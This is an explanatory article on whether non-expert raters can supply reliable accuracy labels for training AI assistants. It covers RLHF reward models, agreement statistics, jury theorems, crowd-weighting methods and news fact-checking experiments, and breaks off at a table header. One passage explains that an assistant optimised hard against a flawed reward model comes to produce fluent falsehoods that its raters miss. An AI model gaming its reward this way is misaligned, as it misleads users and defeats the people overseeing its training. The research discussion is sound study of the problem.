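# Can lay raters supply reliable factual-accuracy signals for training AI assistants?

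## Accuracy ratings and how assistants are trained on them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They need further training before they can usefully answer questions, and part of that training relies on human judgment. People mark which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is accurate, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer people approved. Many of these raters have no special knowledge of the subjects they judge. Their individual mistakes matter less if their combined judgments are reliable. Researchers have tested this extensively, often with news stories and social media posts.

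A question from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, shows why accuracy can be hard for lay raters to judge. A patient with subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin) asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. A doctor said no, explaining that the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs, and that lung reduction surgery is an elective procedure that does not treat acute problems like this. The language model GPT-3 answered in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay rater, someone without professional training in fact-checking or the subject, would have to choose between the doctor's clipped, technical answer and a clear, suitably modest one that is wrong if the doctor is right.

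In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay people medical answers from doctors and GPT-3, one at a time and without naming the source. Participants rated 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 87% of the "low accuracy" AI answers and 95% of the "high accuracy" ones. Four physicians had graded the AI answers strictly, so that even an answer with three grades of "maybe" and one "yes" counted as low accuracy. Some of the "valid" ratings in that group may therefore have been defensible, and GPT-3 is an old model. Still, the lay ratings only weakly separated the answers physicians endorsed from those they doubted.

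In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that, under new internal guidance, contractors evaluating Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts far outside their expertise. They were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work.

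### From a choice to a training signal

The standard method for training on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank alternative answers to the same prompt. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how raters would judge it. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant by trial and reward until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

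The third step is where a rater's choice becomes a number. In the usual set-up, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, the reward model gives answer A a score a and answer B a score b, and the gap between them fixes the predicted chance that a rater picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model scores the doctor's answer 1 and GPT-3's answer 0, which implies a 27% chance that the rater picks GPT-3's answer. The rater does pick it, so the loss is 1.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be only 0.31, so training moves them in that direction. The formula has no term for the facts about lungs, so a mistaken choice enters it in the same way as a well-informed one.

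A single rating error has almost no effect among many thousands of comparisons. But if raters regularly favor smooth wording when they cannot judge the content, the reward model learns to score smooth wording higher because it predicts their choices. In the last step, the assistant generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them without human review, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The raters' habit therefore also affects how the assistant answers questions that no rater saw.

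Developers have varied this method. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the ranked pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, but it needs the same labels. Lambert stresses that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. AI raters (models that judge other models' output) also now supply many of the labels, although Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) hold in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement".

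### What a label records

The rater in the HealthTap case produced a preference label, which records which of two answers a person likes better overall. A correctness label records whether an answer or claim is factually right. People easily confuse the two because raters often believe the answer they prefer. But Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often not correct. It is only better than the alternative, perhaps because it is clearer or safer, and both answers may be wrong. Accuracy is one factor in the choice, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors carry low weight in people's overall scores.

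Correctness labels call for a different kind of reward model, one that learns to output the probability that an answer is correct. Each answer is labelled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, so no second answer is needed for comparison. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the loss is 0.22 when the label is 1 and 1.61 when it is 0. A false label therefore pushes the model strongly towards a wrong prediction. Developers can also train an ordinary reward model on correctness labels by pairing a correct answer, marked "chosen", with an incorrect one, marked "rejected". A program can often label answers in mathematics, but no such program exists for the question about lung surgery, so a person has to judge those answers.

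Coyne's main argument distinguishes two roles that raters can play. When a developer asks which answer they like, their replies may carry a kind of authority, as votes do, and disagreement among them is a fact about the population. Raters who are asked whether an answer is true serve instead as evidence about something outside themselves. They can be mistaken, their credentials matter, and a developer who relies on a majority vote needs a reason to think that majorities tend to be right. Accuracy ratings belong entirely to the second role. A preference label mixes the two, and nobody can tell from the label alone how much of each went into it.

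A rater can judge a whole answer or a single claim within it. Suppose an eight-sentence answer about a medicine has one sentence that gives a wrong dose and is otherwise correct. Rating each claim separately identifies the wrong dose. Someone rating the whole answer has to weigh that dangerous error against seven good sentences, and two careful raters may weigh it differently. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people rate single sentences from Gemini's answers because reliable reference labels were easier to collect that way.

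### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers generally test how well lay raters judge accuracy by comparing their judgments with those of experts (professional fact-checkers, journalists or subject specialists). The lay raters usually come from online labour markets. Jain and colleagues, for example, recruited theirs on Prolific, from a pool screened for general competence but not for skill at verifying facts. Who counts as a lay rater depends on the subject, since a surgeon is a lay rater of questions about tax law. Some people don't fit clearly into either group. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which compared ten lay people with five physicians on chatbots' medical answers, excluded medical students for that reason.

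Before comparing the groups, researchers usually combine several lay ratings of each item into one. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three of five raters call a claim true, the combined rating is "true". With more than two options, the most popular one wins, even without a majority. Researchers still have to make some decisions, such as how to count ties. Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate", along with ratings of "unsupported" and "disputed".

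Percentage accuracy is the share of items on which a verdict matches the expert's. The measure is simple but can be misleading. If experts call eight of ten claims true and two false, a rater who marks all ten true without reading them scores 80%.

Kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The rater who calls everything true would match the experts 80% of the time by chance, and so has a kappa of 0. Suppose another rater, like the experts, calls eight claims true and two false, but is wrong about one of each. That rater is also 80% accurate, but chance agreement is 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Randolph's version assumes that guesses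 are spread evenly across the available categories, so it would put chance agreement at 50% here and give both raters a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

Many studies collect ratings on a scale, which requires other measures. Correlation (Pearson's r, from −1 to 1) measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If experts rate three claims 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and the crowd's averages are 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the crowd rated every claim above the midpoint, including one the experts think is probably false. If the crowd swapped its last two ratings, the correlation would drop to 0.5. High correlation therefore shows that a crowd puts claims in the right order, which is most of what a reward model trained on pairs needs. It does not show where to draw the line between true and false, which a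 correctness label requires.

The area under the curve (AUC) also measures order, but it treats the experts' verdicts as yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher crowd rating than a randomly chosen untrue one. Suppose the crowd rates two true items 6 and 4, and two untrue items 5 and 2. The true item is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average.

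### How far experts agree with one another

All of these measures use the expert verdict as an imperfect stand-in for the truth. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, with a correlation of 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. When they sorted the articles into categories such as true, misleading and false, all three agreed on 49.3% of them (kappa = 0.38).

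*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), a study of fact-checking on Twitter, however, reports that the verdicts of professional fact-checking organisations typically agree very closely. The choice of claims may explain part of the difference between this finding and Allen and colleagues' results. An organisation that picks its own claims can concentrate on those it is able to settle, whereas Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had to judge whatever the algorithm had flagged. Rating an assistant's answers looks much more like the second situation, because users choose the questions. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Allen and colleagues also cite a correlation of only 0.66 between the ratings of two well-known American organisations, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact.

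Some disagreement comes from differences in rating scales. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd ratings on a five-level scale with verdicts from PolitiFact, which uses six levels, and from the Australian service RMIT ABC Fact Check, which uses three. Researchers have to merge levels to compare these ratings, and the agreement they find depends partly on which levels they merge.

The unit being rated matters for experts too. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, asked six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as wholes and sometimes sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness, by Randolph's kappa, was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. Rating every sentence took longer, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, but rating a sample of three sentences brought the time back down. Answers written by doctors scored 0.78 for correctness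 as wholes and 0.99 by the sentence, while the scores of longer answers from two language models changed far less. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians were marking the doctors' answers down for brevity. If so, even a physician's correctness rating of a whole answer can reflect something other than correctness. Sentence ratings, however, can't capture omissions, because no single sentence shows what an answer leaves out.

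Knowing who wrote an answer can also sway experts. In a side experiment by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while ratings from physicians who did not know the source showed no significant difference. The two groups were small and contained different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the contrast.

A lay crowd cannot reasonably be expected to match every expert verdict, since experts disagree with each other. Allen and colleagues use a fairer standard, which is whether a crowd agrees with a fact-checker about as well as another fact-checker would. The answer may vary with the crowd's size, its politics and the subject. Even if a crowd meets this standard, its ratings may still not be good enough to train on. Suppose two crowds each match the experts on 90 answers out of 100. One crowd's ten mistakes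 are scattered at random, while the other's are all fluent falsehoods that it took for true. The crowds are equally accurate, but a reward model trained on the second crowd's labels will tend to score fluent falsehoods highly. Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective", prone to over-optimization, and an assistant trained hard against that second reward model would make more of the errors that its raters miss.

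## When averaging many judgments corrects errors and when it does not

When enough people judge the same claim, their scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, but no amount of averaging removes mistakes that most of them share. Condorcet analyzed the first case in 1785, and his jury theorem is still the usual starting point for arguments that crowds are wise.

### Independent votes

The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each member has the same probability p of picking the correct answer, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

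P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If every rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time with five raters and about 85% with 25. If every rater is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 32% and 15%, so adding raters makes the vote less accurate.

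Adding two voters to a crowd shows why the threshold is 50%. The newcomers can change the result only if one original voter broke a tie among the others. In that case, if each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers correct a wrong result with probability (1 − p)p², since the tie-breaker must be wrong and both newcomers right. They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)², since the tie-breaker must be right and both newcomers wrong. At p = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the newcomers help more often than they hurt, and the reverse holds when p is below 0.5.

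Condorcet concluded that larger groups do better and that very large groups are almost never wrong. Both conclusions are controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, and later theorists have derived rival results, including some in which a fairly small group does best.

Much of the dispute is about whether the votes are independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's jury theorem requires jurors' votes to have no common cause more recent than the facts of the case. Real jurors also share the evidence. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten and every juror follows it, a jury of any size will be wrong in those cases. Similarly, adding more lay raters won't correct an error if they all follow the same misleading headline.

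Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, add that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. For a single claim, raters' mistakes may well be independent, because whatever makes the claim confusing is held constant. But we can't assume that each rater is more likely than not to be right about it, since some claims mislead most people.

Suppose raters judge ten claims. Each rater has a 70% chance of being right on eight of them, but only a 20% chance on the other two, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 60%. A crowd of five is right 68% of the time, as the theorem predicts for raters with 60% accuracy. But a crowd of 25 is right 79% of the time, not the 85% the theorem predicts, and no crowd can do better than 80%, because a large one is almost certain to get the two misleading claims wrong. A researcher who tested only small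 crowds would not notice this limit.

### Rater noise and shared error

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had lay people rate how misleading news articles were, and offered a simple model of the ratings:

judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the rating an article deserves. The group offset is the raters' shared error, the gap between that rating and the average the whole pool of raters would give. It may come from limited expertise or from ideology. Rater noise is everything that makes one person's rating differ from the pool's average, including fatigue and distraction.

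Suppose an article deserves a 6 on a seven-point scale, where 7 means false or extremely misleading, but the average rating from the whole pool of raters would be 4. Five raters from the pool give it 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a mean of 4. Adding a thousand more raters from the same pool would leave the mean at about 4.

The benefit of averaging can be calculated. Let each rating have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors across many claims. When k errors are added up, the variance of the sum contains k terms of σ², one for each rater, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by k² gives

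variance of the mean error = σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The term divided by k is the noise, which shrinks as the crowd grows. The ρσ² term comes from the group offset and stays the same. The formula also leaves out any error that is constant across all claims, such as rating everything one point too generously, and correlations do not detect this kind of error either.

The mean of m fully independent ratings would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective crowd size, the number of independent raters who would do as well as the actual crowd:

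m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With ρ at 0.2, 25 raters are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones. Paying for 75 more raises the equivalent number only to 4.8, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

Some of the clearest measurements of ρ come from AI raters. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Repeated ratings from a single model can add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025),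 going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings for the most correlated model only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Human annotators seem to be more independent than the models. Kohli's figures for humans on three datasets were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. But Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. The comparison therefore probably overstates the humans' independence.

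Effective size measures how much independent information a crowd holds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. In the example of the ten claims, the raters' errors correlate at 1/6, so the crowd of 25 has an effective size of 5. The majority of five independent raters would be right 68% of the time, but the majority of that crowd is right 79% of the time.

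Hossain and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy among AI raters. Three leading models from different developers shared so many errors that their effective size was 1.4, yet their majority picked the better answer in 93% of pairs. Five weaker models were more independent, with an effective size of 2.8, but this did not make up for their lower individual accuracy, and their majority was right only about 70% of the time.

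### Why consistent raters can still be wrong

Resnick and colleagues' data show what averaging does to the noise in lay ratings. When each lay rater had searched for evidence before judging, the ratings of two randomly chosen people correlated at 0.47. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from the theory of testing, predicts how strongly the averages of two separate groups of k raters should correlate if single raters correlate at r:

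r_k = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For groups of 18, this gives (18 × 0.47) / (1 + 17 × 0.47), or 0.94, which matches what Resnick and colleagues observed. At that size, noise accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the group averages, so a second group of 18 would rank the articles in nearly the same order.

The same averages correlated at only 0.74 with the ratings of a single journalist. The formula resembles the one for effective crowd size, but it uses r, the correlation between ratings, instead of ρ, the correlation between errors. Two ratings can agree because both reflect the truth or because both contain the same group offset, and the 0.94 does not separate these causes. If all the raters judged articles by how professional the website looked, their averages could correlate almost perfectly with each other and still be useless as a guide to accuracy.

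Part of the drop from 0.94 to 0.74 comes from noise in the journalists' ratings, since two journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.65 on average. If their disagreements are pure noise, even ratings that matched the journalists' consensus exactly would correlate with one journalist's ratings at only √0.65, or about 0.81. The small amount of noise left in the average of 18 lay raters lowers this limit to 0.81 × √0.94, or about 0.78. The observed 0.74 is close to that limit, and dividing 0.74 by 0.78 suggests that the lay consensus and the journalists' consensus correlate at about 0.95.

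That estimate is encouraging, but it rests on four journalists and measures agreement between two groups. If journalists and lay raters were wrong about the same articles in the same direction, the correlation would go up. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether the journalists were biased.

Resnick and colleagues also found a case in which raters agreed more but were less accurate. Some raters reviewed links that earlier raters had found instead of searching for evidence themselves. These raters agreed with one another more than those who had searched alone (an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement among many raters, of 0.51 instead of 0.46), but in groups of five or more, their averages matched the journalists' judgments less well. The researchers suggest that looking at the same links may have led people into the same errors. A developer who judged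 the two procedures by rater agreement would have picked the worse one.

### Giving better raters more weight

Majority voting counts every rater equally. If some raters are much better than others, giving them more weight should help, but without an answer key it is not obvious who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each observer's error rate from the pattern of agreement alone. Their application was patient records, where the true value is often unavailable. In the simplified version that Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze, each rater has a single accuracy, and the procedure can run like this:

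1. Make a first guess at how likely each claim is to be true, for example from the share of raters who called it true.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing that person's votes with the guesses. If a claim looks 80% likely to be true, a vote of "true" counts as 0.8 of a correct answer.
3. Use these accuracies and the votes to recalculate how likely each claim is to be true.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

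The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a rater who is 90% accurate calls a claim true and two raters who are each 60% accurate call it false. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the claim is true and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is false. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the claim is now 80% likely to be true, so the more accurate rater's vote outweighs the other two.

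The gain can be large when a few experts are among people who are guessing. In a crowd of 101 where five always know the answer and the rest toss a coin, the majority is right only about 70% of the time. With enough claims, the five can be identified because they always agree with one another. Gao and Zhou prove that when the crowd is very large and the proportion of experts is small enough, majority voting does no better than chance, while Dawid and Skene's method makes almost no errors.

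Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this assumption as a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. When most raters believe the same fluent falsehoods, however, weighting can produce worse results than a plain vote. The initial guesses about those claims are wrong, so the raters who were fooled appear accurate because they match the guesses, and the few who caught the error lose weight.

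The method also cannot distinguish, from the votes alone, a set of answers from its exact reverse. If every "true" and "false" were swapped and every rater's accuracy of 0.7 became 0.3, the votes would fit equally well. Gao and Zhou choose the version in which the raters' average accuracy is above one half. The method therefore still assumes the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem, and nobody can check that assumption without some claims whose answers they already know.

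The method can also do badly when raters know about different things. In another of Gao and Zhou's examples, half the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the reverse is true of the other half. The method learns mostly from the common items, so it gives most weight to the first half, even on the rare items where they are guessing. Majority voting does better because it counts all votes equally. Questions to an AI assistant cover many subjects, so a nurse who guesses about tax law could lose influence over medical answers if tax questions are more common.

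Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, tested such assumptions on seven sets of real crowd labels. The assumption that each worker has one constant accuracy failed in all seven. The typical worker's accuracy differed between the two categories of item by 7 to 41 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Dawid and Skene's original model allows for this by estimating separate error rates for each true answer, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between items in the same category, which most of the datasets also had.

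Burrell and Schoenebeck found little sign of the exceptionally reliable workers whom weighting is supposed to find. They cite earlier work in which many elaborate methods did no better than a majority vote once each item had about five labels. Reweighting cannot recover information that is missing from all the votes, and in Kohli's tests on AI raters, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

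### The surprisingly popular answer

Votes can sometimes reveal a minority who know better, but only if raters answer an extra question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state, and they expected almost everyone to agree. The no voters expected to be in the minority. As a result, the average predicted vote for "yes" was higher than the actual vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is,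 "yes" got more votes than people had predicted, so the rule kept the correct majority answer.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital if it is not, and 90% say so if it is. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that somewhere between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is about 60%, lower than predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

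Asking people how confident they are would not replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct idealized versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions in which 67% of people vote yes and confidence on each side is identical, although the correct answers differ. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Predictions can distinguish the two questions, because people would on average expect a yes vote of about 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, compared with the actual 67% for both.

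Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions. The general knowledge study was the only one to recruit from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Its participants mostly predicted splits close to even, which gave the rule few chances to overturn a majority. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find prediction too hard may answer 50:50, which moves the result back towards majority opinion.

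The rule assumes that an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false, and that raters have some sense of how others will vote. Either assumption may fail for contested claims. If 30% of raters believe a fabricated quotation but raters predicted, on average, that only 15% would, the quotation is surprisingly popular and the rule would classify it as genuine. The rule also fails when the available evidence misleads even the best-informed raters, because it can only find the answer that fits what people know. Raters promoting a cause can cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they favor, although Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that makes honest answers more profitable.

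### How much crowds improve on individuals

How often real questions fall into the favorable case has to be measured. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people on Mechanical Turk to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. The questions ranged from the calories in a dish to the language of a recording. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

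On a single question, the crowd did only modestly better than its members, ranking on average at the 66th percentile of individuals on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. It beat nearly everyone on some questions and ranked below the average person on others, though the handling of ties explains much of the latter. Over a whole subject of 20 questions, the crowd ranked much higher, at the 86th percentile in numerical subjects and the 87th in multiple-choice ones. The crowd is more consistent than individuals, who often do well on one question and badly on the next.

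The crowd ranked higher against individuals over a whole subject than on single questions, and the gain was larger when the subject had few consistent experts. Few people are reliably good at guessing retail prices, and the crowd's rank there rose by 32 percentile points. Its rank rose by only 13 points for country populations, because some people are reliably good at estimating them and the crowd never overtook those people.

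The crowd outranked most individuals, but its most popular answer was still wrong on 28% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 75% for random guessing. Only one of the 50 subject areas involved judging whether news stories were real, and participants were told not to look anything up, so the averages are weak evidence about how well crowds check facts.

Simoiu and colleagues also tested what happens when people see each other's answers. Showing them the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident participants, made no significant difference. Showing them the most popular answers so far reduced the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. If the first three answers were poor, later participants tended to follow them and the crowd did not recover. A rating interface that displays a running tally can thus cause later raters to share the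 first few raters' random errors.

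## News experiments: how large a lay crowd matches a fact-checker

In late 2019 and early 2020, three American research teams set out to measure how many lay raters it takes to match one professional fact-checker. The teams discussed their designs with each other and used some of the same articles. One team concluded that a small crowd can match fact-checkers, another concluded that it cannot, and the third found that it depends on what raters do before they rate an article.

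### Judging from a headline

The most cited result comes from Allen and colleagues, who used 207 articles from a set of 796 that Facebook supplied. Facebook's algorithms had favored posts that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or had been shared by many people. The researchers removed 299 articles with no factual claim in the headline or lede (the opening sentence) and 34 with dead links, then drew the 207 at random from the rest.

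They then recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 20 articles each. These raters saw only the headline and lede, and half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. They used seven-point scales to answer seven questions, such as whether the event happened and whether the article was unbiased. The researchers averaged the answers into one score. Each rating took 36 seconds on average. The three fact-checkers answered the same questions after reading the whole article and researching its main claim.

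Each article received about 100 lay ratings, so the researchers could simulate crowds of different sizes. For a crowd of ten, they randomly drew ratings from five Democrats and five Republicans for each article and averaged them. They then correlated these averages with the fact-checkers' average ratings across all 207 articles. They repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size, up to 26.

A crowd of eight who knew the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58, and a crowd of twelve who did not know it reached 0.57. Neither was significantly lower than the 0.62 correlation between one fact-checker and another. With 22 raters who knew the publisher, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62. The crowds did about as well on political articles as on others, although the fact-checkers agreed with each other less on the political ones.

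Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could pick out the articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true. The AUC, the chance that a true article gets a higher rating than an untrue one, leveled off at about 26 raters, reaching 0.86 with the publisher's name shown and 0.83 without it. The AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 for the 102 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the other 105. Some of that gap arises because a two-to-one verdict is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. The disputed articles may also have been harder for everyone to judge.

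To label articles as true or untrue, the researchers chose the cutoff on the rating scale that worked best for 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The crowd's verdicts were right 82.6% of the time when the fact-checkers agreed on every article and 74.2% when they agreed on none. The best cutoff was slightly above the middle of the scale, so a developer who split the scale in half would mark too many articles as true. Finding the right cutoff requires some expert verdicts.

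At 15 cents a minute, ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article. Raters with above-average political knowledge, or who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, agreed with the fact-checkers more than other raters did. But a crowd of 26 such raters was not significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26. Selecting them mainly saved money, because about half as many were enough to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

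### Scoring the crowd and the fact-checker alike

The comparison with 0.62 overstates how well the crowd did relative to a fact-checker. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd's ratings with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, but compared each fact-checker's ratings with only one colleague's. An average of three is less noisy than one person's ratings, so almost any reasonable set of ratings will correlate better with it.

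The crowd of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. This estimate assumes that the three fact-checkers' ratings have the same variance and that each pair correlates at 0.62. The variance of their average is then (1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3, or about 0.75 times that of one fact-checker, so the standard deviation is about 0.86 times as large, and 0.66 × 0.86 is about 0.57. Under the same assumptions, a fourth fact-checker would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three.

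Resnick and colleagues noticed the mismatch and pointed to an appendix in which Allen and colleagues had made the fairer comparison. There, the average of fifty lay raters scored slightly below one fact-checker, which is still a strong result for people who spent half a minute on a headline.

### New stories from unreliable sites

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had lay people and professional fact-checkers judge news articles within 72 hours of publication. They grouped low-quality news sites as left-leaning, right-leaning or without a clear leaning, and each day took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each group. They collected 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles.

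*Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, an announcement from CSMaP, the team's research center at New York University, adds that about 90 Americans and six fact-checkers saw each article. The researchers drew crowds of one to 25 people from the lay group. They counted a crowd's verdict as right if it matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict.

Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report in *A Modest Ox* that crowds using simple rules, such as taking the most popular answer, were right less than 63% of the time, whether the researchers picked the members at random or balanced them politically. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. By comparison, a single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time.

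The team also used machine learning instead of counting votes, training programs on articles with known verdicts to make predictions from a crowd's answers. Most of these methods did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68% on a set of articles where the fact-checkers' benchmark was 69.4%. One used 25 ordinary people and the other used ten with high political knowledge. The remaining gap is small, but these were the best of several attempts, so they would probably do slightly worse on new articles. Learned aggregation can extend the work of fact-checkers, but it needs expert verdicts for training.

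The benchmark in this study has problems too. Resnick and colleagues point out that Godel's team compared the crowd with the whole panel of fact-checkers, but had to compare each fact-checker with a panel one person smaller. A smaller panel's verdict is noisier, which probably made the benchmark too low. But the team counted a tie among fact-checkers as "not misinformation", which could have raised the benchmark instead. Sanderson and Tucker add that their fact-checkers did only internet research. A fuller investigation, with calls to the original sources, would probably have made them agree more and left the crowd further behind.

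Chance may also have played a part. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a panel with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score from 57% to 73% on 135 articles. For two independent samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 10-point gap between the simple crowds and the fact-checkers. The actual margin is probably narrower, because the crowd and the fact-checkers judged the same articles and probably found the same ones difficult. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

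### What searching for evidence adds

Resnick and colleagues reused most of the articles from both of the other teams, 368 in all. They included mainstream news stories that Godel's team had collected but left out of its published analysis. They assigned lay raters from Mechanical Turk to one of three procedures:

- Some raters opened the article, skimmed it for about a minute and rated how misleading it was.
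- Others also spent up to five minutes searching for evidence, and pasted in the most convincing link they found.
- A third group looked at up to four links that the searchers had found, and did no searching of their own.

Every article received 54 ratings under each procedure, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

This team took care to score crowds and professionals in the same way. The researchers set aside one of their four journalists and measured how well a panel's average rating correlated with that journalist's ratings. They repeated this with each journalist in turn. The averages of two and three journalists reached 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.65 for one. The researchers could then work out how many lay raters it took to reach each of these levels:

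| Panel to match | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
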